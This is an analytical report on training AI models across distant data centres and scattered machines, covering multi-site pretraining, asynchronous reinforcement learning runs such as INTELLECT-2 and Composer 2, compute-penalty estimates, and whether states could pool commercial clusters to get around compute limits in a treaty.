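Epoch AI's 2025 study of power contains the most detailed public calculation for a training run over long distances. Few places can supply 10 gigawatts to a single customer, but many American gas power plants stand idle for most of the year because they run only when demand peaks. Epoch AI chose 23 plants in the eastern half of the country, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect the data centres in a ring.

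The sites would hold 51,000 racks with 72 Nvidia chips each, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% of peak speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training. The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The sites use ordinary data parallelism, and each processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. A step lasts 4.8 seconds, as calculated in the first section, so Epoch AI's 5% limit leaves about 0.24 seconds for the exchange.

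The gradient has 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 quadrillion bits. A link of 6 million Gbps can send that in 0.19 seconds. Signals need another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring, and the equipment along the way adds a negligible delay. The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer than in a single cluster. Distance has little effect, since doubling the ring's length would add another 0.024 seconds, or 0.5% of a step.

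Each link would carry 30 times as much data as the transatlantic cable MAREA, but the racks could easily supply that much. Even the smallest site would have 1,530 racks, whose outside ports could carry a total of 44 million Gbps, while its two links would together need 12 million Gbps.

| Part of the project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Fibre, including installation | $290 million |
| Network switches at all 23 sites | $120 million |
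| Construction of the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.5% to the cost of construction, and less than 0.2% to the total cost including chips. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated the network's cost tenfold, it would still be less than 2% of the total. A company that can lay its own fibre can therefore pay for the network instead of switching to low-communication training, and so avoid that method's compute penalty.

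This conclusion depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated that batches of 1.1 billion tokens would still be efficient, whereas DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million. At that size, the same chips would finish a step in about 0.27 seconds, so a 0.22-second exchange would make the run about 80% longer unless it overlapped with computation. More bandwidth alone couldn't bring the delay down to 5%, because the signals' travel time would be about 9% of a step. If very large batches turn out to work badly, even a company with unlimited fibre might want to synchronise less often.

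The study is also a calculation, not a construction plan. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that these particular plants could spare so much capacity, and it expects that getting permits for fibre across several states would be complicated.

### Core Automation's two sites

Companies without such fibre need a method that suits slower links. In November 2026, the company Core Automation described a run that used one in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*. The company trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. The sites had different chips and were connected by a 25 Gbps link. Sending one full 16-bit gradient over that link would take 20 seconds, so with ordinary training and steps of a few seconds, the chips would have spent most of their time waiting.

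Core Automation measured about 1% fewer bits per byte than with standard training at equal compute. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Under a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to different models, that gain is equivalent to roughly 22% more compute.

DiLoCo with two replicas also beat ordinary training in the larger runs by Charles and colleagues, but only by 0.1% to 0.2%. Part of Core Automation's larger gain may therefore come from differences in tuning or optimisers rather than from the split. Model quality is also easiest to maintain with only two sites.

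The run is more important as evidence about distance and hardware. Google had already used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. Core Automation's sites were much further apart than any two places in the mainland United States and used different chips, but neither difference made the model worse.

### Why companies spread out

Power is the reason companies emphasise most. Koley and Singh point out that moving data through fibre is far easier than moving electricity, so Google builds data centres near sources of power and uses its network to combine them. Microsoft likewise cites land and power as its reasons for putting the second Fairwater site so far from the first.

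Epoch AI's study explains why so much power is hard to get in one place. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer who might go bankrupt or need less electricity than expected. A smaller customer is easier to replace. Smaller sites can also use existing spare capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

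Hardware failures are a separate reason to favour low-communication methods over ordinary training. In OpenAI's video about GPT-4.5, an engineer named fault tolerance as the main requirement for the next tenfold increase in scale, and said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could handle. Decoupled DiLoCo's tolerance of failures could be useful even within a single campus.

Douillard adds that a large company has unused chips in various places, often too few at any one site for a big run. New generations of chips also reach sites at different times, so the company ends up with a mixture of old and new. If one run can use them all, the company gets more computing power and the older chips stay useful for longer.

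### What stays concentrated

The sites that share a training run can still be very large. The smallest one in Epoch AI's study would have about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than 27 times the example threshold of 10,000 in the first section. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Guthrie describes each Fairwater data centre as one cluster that can hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The company puts the racks on two floors to shorten the cables, because every extra metre adds delay.

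A site of this size can complete any publicly known training run on its own. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. At that rate, Grok 4's training would take about 33 days. Lee expected the Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about nine the size of Grok 4's.

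Companies also keep making their campuses bigger. Epoch AI expected single sites to reach up to about a gigawatt, and companies to link several sites once they needed more than 10 gigawatts in total. Colossus 2 has already passed one gigawatt. The developer Crusoe has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that can grow to 10 gigawatts.

A single campus is easier to build and run than several distant sites. The company deals with one set of local authorities, needs skilled workers in only one place, and doesn't have to coordinate a training job over long cables. Any training method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, but a future method that requires much more communication might not work across distant sites.

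Ownership is also concentrated. Google trained Gemini on its own chips over its own network, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on clusters that all belonged to Microsoft. A single owner can standardise the software, reserve the cables for one run and move other customers' work out of the way. A state that wanted to combine clusters from several companies would have to get each company to do this.

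## Reinforcement learning across scattered machines

The runs described so far were mostly pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. RL is easier to spread across distant machines than pretraining because many of the machines never have to exchange gradients.

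In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of, for instance, 16 attempts at the same problem. The training step then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. No attempt depends on any other, so a machine with its own copy of the model can write attempts for minutes without contacting other machines. It then sends back the finished text and receives new weights.

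Generating text also takes less memory than training, since the machine doesn't need to store AdamW's running averages. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, which fits on two servers with eight H100s each. Training the same model takes at least 150 H100s.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

In the simplest version of RL, the generators write a batch of attempts and wait while the trainers update the weights, then the trainers wait for the next batch. Asynchronous RL keeps both groups busy:

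1. The trainers send out the current weights.
2. The generators write attempts with these weights, and a scoring program marks them.
3. Meanwhile, the trainers update the model using attempts from an earlier version.
4. The generators switch to the new weights when they arrive, and the cycle continues.

The trainers always learn from attempts by a slightly outdated model, often 2 to 5 steps old according to Epoch AI. The current model would write somewhat different attempts, so the trainers correct for the difference. They multiply each token's influence by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 20% counts double. When the two versions differ too much, some ratios become extreme and a few tokens can dominate an update.

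Small delays seem to do little harm. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using weights up to four steps old, and its rewards rose as they did in synchronous training. But in *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) tested a delay of eight steps and found that rewards collapsed under one popular algorithm, though not under their own. In their main run, they ignored tokens with ratios outside 0.5 to 5 and discarded any attempt generated by more than eight versions of the model.

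Several versions of the model can write a single attempt because the generators load new weights partway through. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without these mid-attempt updates.

### The traffic of sending out weights

The weights of the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example total 1.6 trillion bits, the same as one gradient. But an RL step takes far longer than a pretraining step because the attempts are long. Each step took about 25 minutes for INTELLECT-3, a model of nearly the same size. At that rate, sending one full copy of the weights to a site every step would average 1.1 Gbps, compared with 160 Gbps for ordinary pretraining.

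If the trainers sent a separate copy of the weights to each of 20 sites, they would need 21 Gbps of upload capacity. Relay servers avoid this by passing the weights along, so the trainers upload them only once or a few times. Within a site, one machine can download the weights and share them over the local network. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight generating chips in a second data centre. The first two chips waited 2.5 seconds for the long-distance transfer, and the others got their copies locally in 0.45 seconds.

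The text sent back is much smaller than the weights. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 attempts per step, each with at most 65,536 tokens. At 8 bytes per token, the text from all sites together is at most about 2 GB per step, while the weights take 212 GB.

The weight transfers can be made smaller too by sending only the weights that changed, because after rounding, few of them change in one step. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that about 1% to 3% changed in the models it measured. Generators usually store weights in a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At the learning rate in the paper's tests, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000001. The trainers keep a more precise copy in which these movements add up, but the 16-bit value changes only about once in 120 steps. Pretraining uses learning rates around a hundred times higher, so most weights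 change at nearly every step and sending only the changed ones doesn't work.

Sending only the changed values made the transfers 79 times smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the generators still got exactly the right weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a reduction of more than 100 times in a live test over the public internet. If the weight transfers in the running example shrank by a factor of 40 to 80, each update would take only 2 to 4 seconds over a 10 Gbps line.

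### INTELLECT-2

In spring 2025, Prime Intellect used asynchronous RL to improve QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A trusted cluster did the training, while anyone could contribute machines to generate the model's attempts at the tasks. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed. The tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing, with a deduction if the reasoning was longer or shorter than requested.

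Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. Sending 62 GB of weights through relay servers took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 Gbps. In the main run, the contributors then needed roughly 29 minutes to supply enough verified attempts, so turning new weights into a usable batch took about 43 minutes. The trainers processed a batch in 21 minutes, so this delay lasted about two rounds of training. The trainers almost never had to wait because they used attempts generated with weights two rounds old.

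Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, partly because Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts that all got the same score. Such groups don't show which attempts were better. Contributors kept generating attempts until there were enough useful groups.

#### Checking the attempts

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model or stopping early. To prevent this, each contributor's software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted machine ran a sample of the finished attempts through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Checking an attempt is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of one at a time.

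Other tests checked for suspicious endings and for signs that a smaller model had chosen the words. The system also assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones. Anyone who failed a check lost their place in the run and paid a penalty. This protects the run better than Covenant's test of whether an update lowers the loss, because the checker can repeat the calculation.

#### Results

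| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 2.2 points is less than one question. The model also didn't learn to keep to the requested length of reasoning. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the base model, which had already been through a lot of RL and had little room to improve. That is plausible, because rewards on the training tasks did rise significantly. But the team didn't repeat the full run in one cluster, so INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence about how well a large model learns this way, though it is good evidence that the logistics work.

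### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token, and the company trained it on 512 H200 chips over two months. During RL, it used 128 chips for training and 352 for generating attempts. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6 for the version produced by Z.ai, the base model's developer. Some of that gain came from fine-tuning on worked examples before RL.

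Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they kept the generators in the same place as the training chips. They explain why the cluster has a fast internal network, but only the 128 training chips had to combine gradients over it. Slow links alone wouldn't have ruled out distant generators. At INTELLECT-2's transfer speed, the weights would have taken 48 minutes to arrive, or about two training steps, and the run allowed for longer delays. The software can also use generators in several clusters. The most likely reason is convenience, since 512 chips are easy enough to rent together and a company doesn't have to check its own machines for fraud.

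### Runs across several regions in 2026

The clearest commercial example is Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning.

Federico Cassano, who led the research, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that one cluster did all the training while smaller clusters around the world generated attempts. He recalled four clusters, whereas Ruan and colleagues count three regions with AI chips and four with ordinary processors that ran the simulated programming environments. Cursor also borrowed chips from its public service when few customers were using them.

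Cursor spread the work because large clusters are hard to find. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, said finding a cluster twice the size would have been significantly harder. The trainers produced a new 1 TB set of weights every 5 to 15 minutes. Sending the full set over a 10 Gbps line would take 13 minutes, but sending only the changes, which were about 20 times smaller, would take 40 seconds.

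Ruan and colleagues measured the slowdown on smaller models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Their system came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. It also produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar, since chips without a fast network between them are cheaper to rent.

### How much of the work can be scattered

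The trainers still need a fast network, so the benefit depends on how much of the work is generation. In INTELLECT-3, 73% of the chips used for RL generated attempts. Cassano thinks such high shares result from inefficient software. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so he argues that with ideal software, generation would need a third as many chips as training, or 25% of the total.

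His calculation gives a lower bound. Memory speed rather than arithmetic often limits text generation, which leaves part of each chip idle. The calculation also assumes the trainers use every attempt. If three-quarters of the attempts are useless, as may happen with very hard tasks, generation needs four times as many chips per useful attempt, and its share rises from 25% to 57% even with ideal software.

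Suppose an RL stage uses 36,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum calculated earlier for a run the size of Grok 4's. If the chips were divided between training and generation as they were for INTELLECT-3, the training cluster would need 9,600, just below the example threshold of 10,000. With Cassano's division, it would need 27,000. In either case, the generators could be in groups of a few servers. A developer might also split the trainers across clusters with a method like DiLoCo, but this would carry the risks to quality described earlier.

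### Pretraining, RL and synthetic data

Leading developers reveal little about how they divide computation between training stages. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor said that Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, used more computation for RL than its base model had used for pretraining. Digital Applied believes the same is now true of leading developers, but its examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek show mainly that later training matters, not how much computation it takes. RL may well use about as much computation as pretraining in some leading models, but this evidence is too limited to estimate RL's share as a percentage.

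Counting FLOP also understates how many chips RL occupies. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints, the same number of FLOP takes twice as much chip time in RL.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is even harder to assign. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train the larger model that wrote its text. Producing synthetic data is even easier to spread across distant machines than RL, because the machines need the weights only once, at the start. Prime Intellect has already done this over the internet in its SYNTHETIC-2 project.

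### What a FLOP limit would miss

A limit on pretraining FLOP alone would still allow a lot of progress. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series with GPT-4o as the base model, and that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. If that is right, a pretraining limit just high enough to allow GPT-4o would have allowed all of these models. The rule would also have to define pretraining carefully, because Cursor's extra training on code used next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but started from a finished model.

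A separate limit on later training, which some treaty proposals include, would close part of this gap, but it would have to specify whether generating attempts counts as training. For INTELLECT-2, counting it makes the total 5.5 times higher, so leaving it out would ignore most of the computation. Including it would require tracking many small sites, which may be doing the same kind of work as an ordinary AI service. The chips Cursor borrowed from its public service kept running a language model as before, so an inspector would have needed Cursor's records to know that the output was being used for training.

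## Whether a state could pool its commercial clusters

A state that can fit a frontier-scale training run on one of its own campuses has no reason to pool smaller clusters, because a single site avoids the compute penalty and is easier to manage. Low-communication training matters more where a treaty has capped or closed the largest sites but left in place the medium-sized clusters that companies run for ordinary customers. It also matters to countries that never had a frontier-sized site.

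China is a borderline case. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used chip sales figures and satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of their estimate for Colossus 2, and it is about 5.5% of the late-November figure given in the first section. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

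China could come close to the largest publicly known training run without pooling clusters. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed, Horinger alone could complete about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve Horinger's total. China would need to pool clusters for a run several times larger than Grok 4's, or if a treaty closed Horinger and the few sites like it.

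### The penalty for many sites

With eight replicas, controlled experiments found model quality close to that of ordinary training. A national pool might have 20 clusters, or 100. Epoch AI starts from a compute penalty of 1.5 at eight replicas and assumes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. For M sites, this gives

$$\text{penalty} = 1.5^{\log_8 M} \approx M^{0.195}$$

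The penalty is then about 1.8 for 20 sites, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI itself calls this extension naive. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their experiments has the same form with a slightly higher exponent, 0.236, and gives 2.0 for 20 sites and almost 9 for 10,000. In both formulas, going from 8 sites to 64 multiplies the penalty by the same factor as going from 1 to 8, and nobody has tested that on a large model.

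The estimate for 20 sites could be too high. The 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas had a penalty of only about 1.25 compared with ordinary training, and extending that figure in the same way gives 1.4 for 20 sites. The estimate could also be too low, because Belilovsky and colleagues' 512-million-parameter model had a 5% higher loss with 32 AdamW replicas. By the conversion used earlier, that is a penalty of about 2.8, whereas Epoch AI's formula gives 2.0. But each of those replicas processed very little text per step, which wouldn't be the case in a large run.

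If the penalty grows in this way, useful computation grows roughly as M^0.8, so doubling the number of equal sites raises it by about 75%. Splitting the same number of chips among more sites increases the penalty. With 200,000 H100-equivalents, the penalty would be about 1.3 for four sites of 50,000 and 2.8 for 200 sites of 1,000. A state would therefore do best to use its largest clusters first. Where several clusters are close together, it could join them with fast fibre and use them to train one replica.

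### Rahman's efficiency model

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published a more detailed model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, multiplies the computation that the chips perform, C, by several factors that are at most 1:

$$C_{\text{quality}} = C \times \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}} \times \eta_{\text{act}} \times \chi$$

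The result is the amount of computation that a single, well-planned run would need to produce an equally good model.

- **Interval.** The factor η_H is 1 − α log₁₀H, with α around 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Synchronising every 50 steps therefore wastes about 9% of the computation.
- **Compression.** Rahman sets η_comp at 0.99 for messages compressed 150-fold, based on Covenant-72B. This may be optimistic, since that run had no single-cluster baseline.
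- **Replica divergence.** The factor η_rep covers the loss from averaging replicas that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually matters most.
- **Splitting the model.** The factor η_act applies only if sites form a pipeline and compress their intermediate results. With eight stages and cautious assumptions, it is about 0.56.
- **Models too small for their compute.** If a site's memory limits the size of the model, the run has to spend its computation on more text than is efficient. With 21 times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, χ falls to 0.37.

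The last two factors matter in Rahman's scenarios because each site has only about 16 H100-equivalents, but they hardly affect a pool of commercial clusters. Ten thousand H100s have 800 TB of memory, enough to hold the weights and AdamW's running averages for a model with more than 60 trillion parameters. The remaining three factors give the following results for models with 91 billion to 250 billion parameters, over 100 Mbps links.

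| Sites | Synchronisation interval | Share of computation kept | Penalty | Penalty by Epoch AI's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 steps | 80% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 19 steps | 60% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 19 steps | 37% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 101 | 19 steps | 26% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 625 | 19 steps | 15% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

The penalty of 1.7 for seven sites looks too high. The penalty was lower in the experiments with eight replicas, which used a much smaller model, and Rahman assumes that divergence shrinks as models grow. Rahman does say that the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic.

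With faster links of 1 Gbps, 16 sites could exchange updates every second step and keep 82% of their computation. If that is right, a state with good links could avoid much of the penalty by synchronising more often. But Belilovsky and colleagues' results suggest that a better optimiser would help more than a faster link.

Rahman also warns that the central factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. A pool of 20 clusters would have only slightly more replicas, but a frontier model would have far more parameters.

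### An example with 20 sites

This example is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular country. Suppose a state can use 20 commercial clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each for 100 days, at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. Together they perform

$$20 \times 10{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.3 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

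With a penalty of 1.8, this is equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single cluster, slightly more than Grok 4's training used. One site with about 110,000 H100-equivalents would do equally well, and Horinger may soon be that large. The other estimates give similar results. A penalty of 1.4 gives 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a penalty of 2.3 gives 4.5 × 10²⁶. Rahman's results imply a penalty of roughly 2.3 for 20 sites.

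#### Links and model size

If the model has 1 trillion parameters, an outer gradient at 4 bits per number is 4 trillion bits. Sending one every 1,000 seconds in a steady stream takes 4 Gbps in each direction between every site and a central synchroniser, which would need 80 Gbps each way. In a ring without a central machine, each link would carry 7.6 Gbps. Ordinary 10 Gbps business lines would barely be enough, if the sites send the model in fragments while they continue training.

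In 1,000 seconds, the 20 clusters would process about 20 billion tokens. With batches of 200 million tokens, each step would take 10 seconds and H would be 100, well within the range researchers have tested. The batch would be about three times DeepSeek-V3's largest, but much smaller than the 1.1 billion tokens that Epoch AI expects to work for bigger runs.

A model of this size would be too small for the run. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would train on about 170 trillion tokens, more than eight times the usual 20 per parameter. Rahman notes that developers have not yet been able to collect even tens of trillions of distinct tokens from the open web. A model with 3 trillion parameters would need only about 60 trillion tokens for the same computation, but each site would need a 12 Gbps link instead of a 4 Gbps one, which would still be easy to rent.

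#### Reliability

Independent replicas also lose less time to hardware failures. In the simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 16 replicas with 150,000 chips between them had a goodput of 99%, compared with 88% for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips when some fail. With 300,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 80%. As a rule of thumb, M replicas lose about as much time as a single replica with 1/M as many chips.

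For 200,000 chips, this would recover about 15% of the computation. But the simulations assume that each chip fails once a year. Rahman cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per chip every six years. At that rate, the benefit would probably be only a few percent.

#### Comparison with the frontier

The pooled run would be well behind the current frontier. If the largest runs are now about ten times the size of Grok 4's, as estimated earlier, they use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost nine times the effective size of the pooled run. To match a run of that size by adding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state would need about 290 clusters, because the penalty would rise to 3. Those clusters would total 2.9 million H100-equivalents, about twice as many as Colossus 2 has, yet Colossus 2 alone could perform more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100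 days.

A treaty could change this comparison by slowing progress everywhere, because developers could then train for longer before a later run overtook theirs. At today's rates of improvement, Rahman calculates that a run is worthwhile only if it takes no more than 4.5 months, half of Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If a treaty reduced annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, this limit would rise to about two years. In that time, the 20 clusters could complete a run equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even with the penalty of 1.8. This result depends mainly on how much a treaty could slow software progress, which is very hard to predict.

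### China's computing network

China has gone furthest in trying to combine scattered clusters under state direction. The American think tank CSIS describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, as China's most ambitious effort to centralise computing resources. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the network pools capacity "much like an electrical grid".

Official plans for the network are mostly about scheduling, which is much easier than training one model across many sites. A scheduler looks for a suitable cluster for each job. Twenty separate jobs can run on 20 clusters that never communicate, but a single training run across those clusters needs all 20 to be available at the same time, run compatible software and exchange data regularly.

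*China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a *People's Daily* article reprinted by the People's Government of Hunan Province, reports that a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitors about 72% of China's AI computing capacity. Its director says efficient scheduling requires this visibility. The article's examples include analysing hospital scans and giving start-ups access to idle machines. It mentions training large models as work that can wait in a queue, but gives no example of a model trained across the network.

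The industry ministry's action plan (工业和信息化部, *算力互联互通行动计划*) set a 2026 target for scheduling work across different owners, chip designs and regions, and a 2028 target for standardised connections between public computing resources nationwide. Progress seems slow. In January 2026, a study by a government research institute (中国信息通信研究院, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025 年)*, 2026) reported that capacity spread across regions and owners was still hard to find, move work to and use well.

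#### The 98% claim

The boldest official claim is that computing centres linked by a research network, which opened in December 2025, reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. Gizmodo (2025) attributes this figure to the project's director, Liu Yunjie, and reports that the network connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical links. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the network more modestly, as test infrastructure for research on future networks. In the demonstration, reported by Tom's Hardware, the network moved 72 TB of data from a radio telescope over 1,000 km. This tested data transfer and did not measure how well clusters can train a model together.

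The 98% may come from an experiment published four months earlier. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes training a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20 chips. It compares training on one cluster with training on two clusters joined by more than 2,000 km of fibre. The two clusters formed an ordinary pipeline and exchanged intermediate results within every training step.

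| Setup | Time per step | Speed relative to one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 60.7 seconds | 100% |
| Two clusters | 68.4 seconds | 89% |
| Two clusters, exchanging data while computing | 64.4 seconds | 94% |
| Two clusters, batch about four times larger | 214.8 seconds | 98% |

The baseline for the last row is a single-cluster run with the same larger batch. These are good results for 24 chips, but the steps lasted a minute or more, which left plenty of time for communication. A cluster of 10,000 chips would process the same small batch in a fraction of a second. The test therefore can't show that large clusters would also reach 98%.

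The team also tested training on a busy network. When other traffic competed for the link, a step took 171 seconds instead of 68. Reserving capacity for the training run brought it back to 70 seconds. Limiting the link between two clusters to 0.4 Gbps slowed a step to 185 seconds. A state using ordinary synchronised training would therefore have to reserve good links between its sites, while DiLoCo and similar methods would be much less sensitive to such delays.

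#### Documented training runs

周 and colleagues complain that Chinese organisations have announced many cross-site training trials but disclosed few details. Some of the published tests are small. *GeoPipe* (2025), for example, used 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and Li, 2026) presents its network as the first production deployment of training across data centres. It can't be the first worldwide, since Google trained Gemini Ultra across data centres in 2023.

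The strongest evidence comes from *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at a Chinese national key laboratory, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The team trained a 100-billion-parameter model in regular operation on more than 10,000 AI chips in up to nine clusters. They report only 6% overhead compared with training in a single cluster, despite frequent failures and changes in the available chips.

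Their method resembles Decoupled DiLoCo but adds a penalty on unusual outer gradients to keep training stable. In controlled experiments, it was up to 4.67 times as efficient as synchronised training across clusters, with no loss of model quality.

This run is much closer to the 20-site example than any public run over the internet is. It shows that distant clusters with different hardware can work on one large model for real use. But the example would need about twice as many clusters, each roughly nine times as large as the average cluster in this run. The 6% overhead is not a measure of the compute penalty, because the evidence on model quality comes from the separate experiments.

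### Practical limits

#### Chips that are already busy

The chips in a commercial cluster can't serve customers and train the state's model at the same time. Tang Daosheng, a senior executive at the Chinese internet company Tencent, said in an interview that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that the shortage was limiting its AI services (杨, 2026, *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*). Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, mainly because it couldn't buy enough chips.

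A government would therefore have to displace other work. Borrowing chips only when demand is low would be less disruptive, and Decoupled DiLoCo lets replicas join and leave during a run. But if only half the pool's capacity is available at any time, the same run takes about twice as long.

#### Different chips and unreliable software

Zhou and colleagues describe China's high-end AI capacity as "few, mixed and scattered". Export controls have made Nvidia's best chips scarce, domestic manufacturers make chips with several incompatible designs, and local governments have built computing centres in many cities.

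Mixing different chips is a manageable problem. *H2* (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of several makes, giving each type a share of the model that suited its speed and memory. The mixed system ran up to 16% faster than expected from the speeds of uniform clusters. In the Purple Mountain test, adding four cards from a Chinese manufacturer to the 24 Nvidia chips reduced the speed per chip by 5%.

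Low-communication methods make mixing chips even easier, because each site can use one type of chip and its own software internally, as long as it can exchange weights in a common format. But the software at each site still has to work, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. With 20 sites and several kinds of chip, engineers would have to find and fix such problems on every system.

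#### Memory and staff

Clusters too small to hold the whole model would add little computing power and would bring the extra losses counted in Rahman's pipeline factor. A state would probably leave them out or use them to generate text for reinforcement learning.

Every site also needs people who can keep a large training run going. Commercial operators have staff for maintaining the machines, but few have trained a frontier model. A central team could run the training if the owners gave it enough control over their systems.

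#### Owners

Gaining control of the clusters may be the hardest part. 周 and colleagues concluded that differences in ownership were becoming a bigger obstacle than differences in technology. Owners have their own security rules, want to decide who uses their machines, and don't necessarily trust one another with data. According to the white paper, none of the earlier Chinese trials had combined clusters with different owners.

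Some difficulties are mundane. Separately designed networks may use the same internal addresses, and each company ranks its customers' jobs by its own rules. A conventional training job needs all its sites at once, so if one owner gives its chips to a more important customer, the other sites must stop too. In one Purple Mountain test, another job took the chips at one site before training could begin, and the scheduler had to remove lower-priority work to free them. A run with independent replicas could continue without the missing site, though more slowly.

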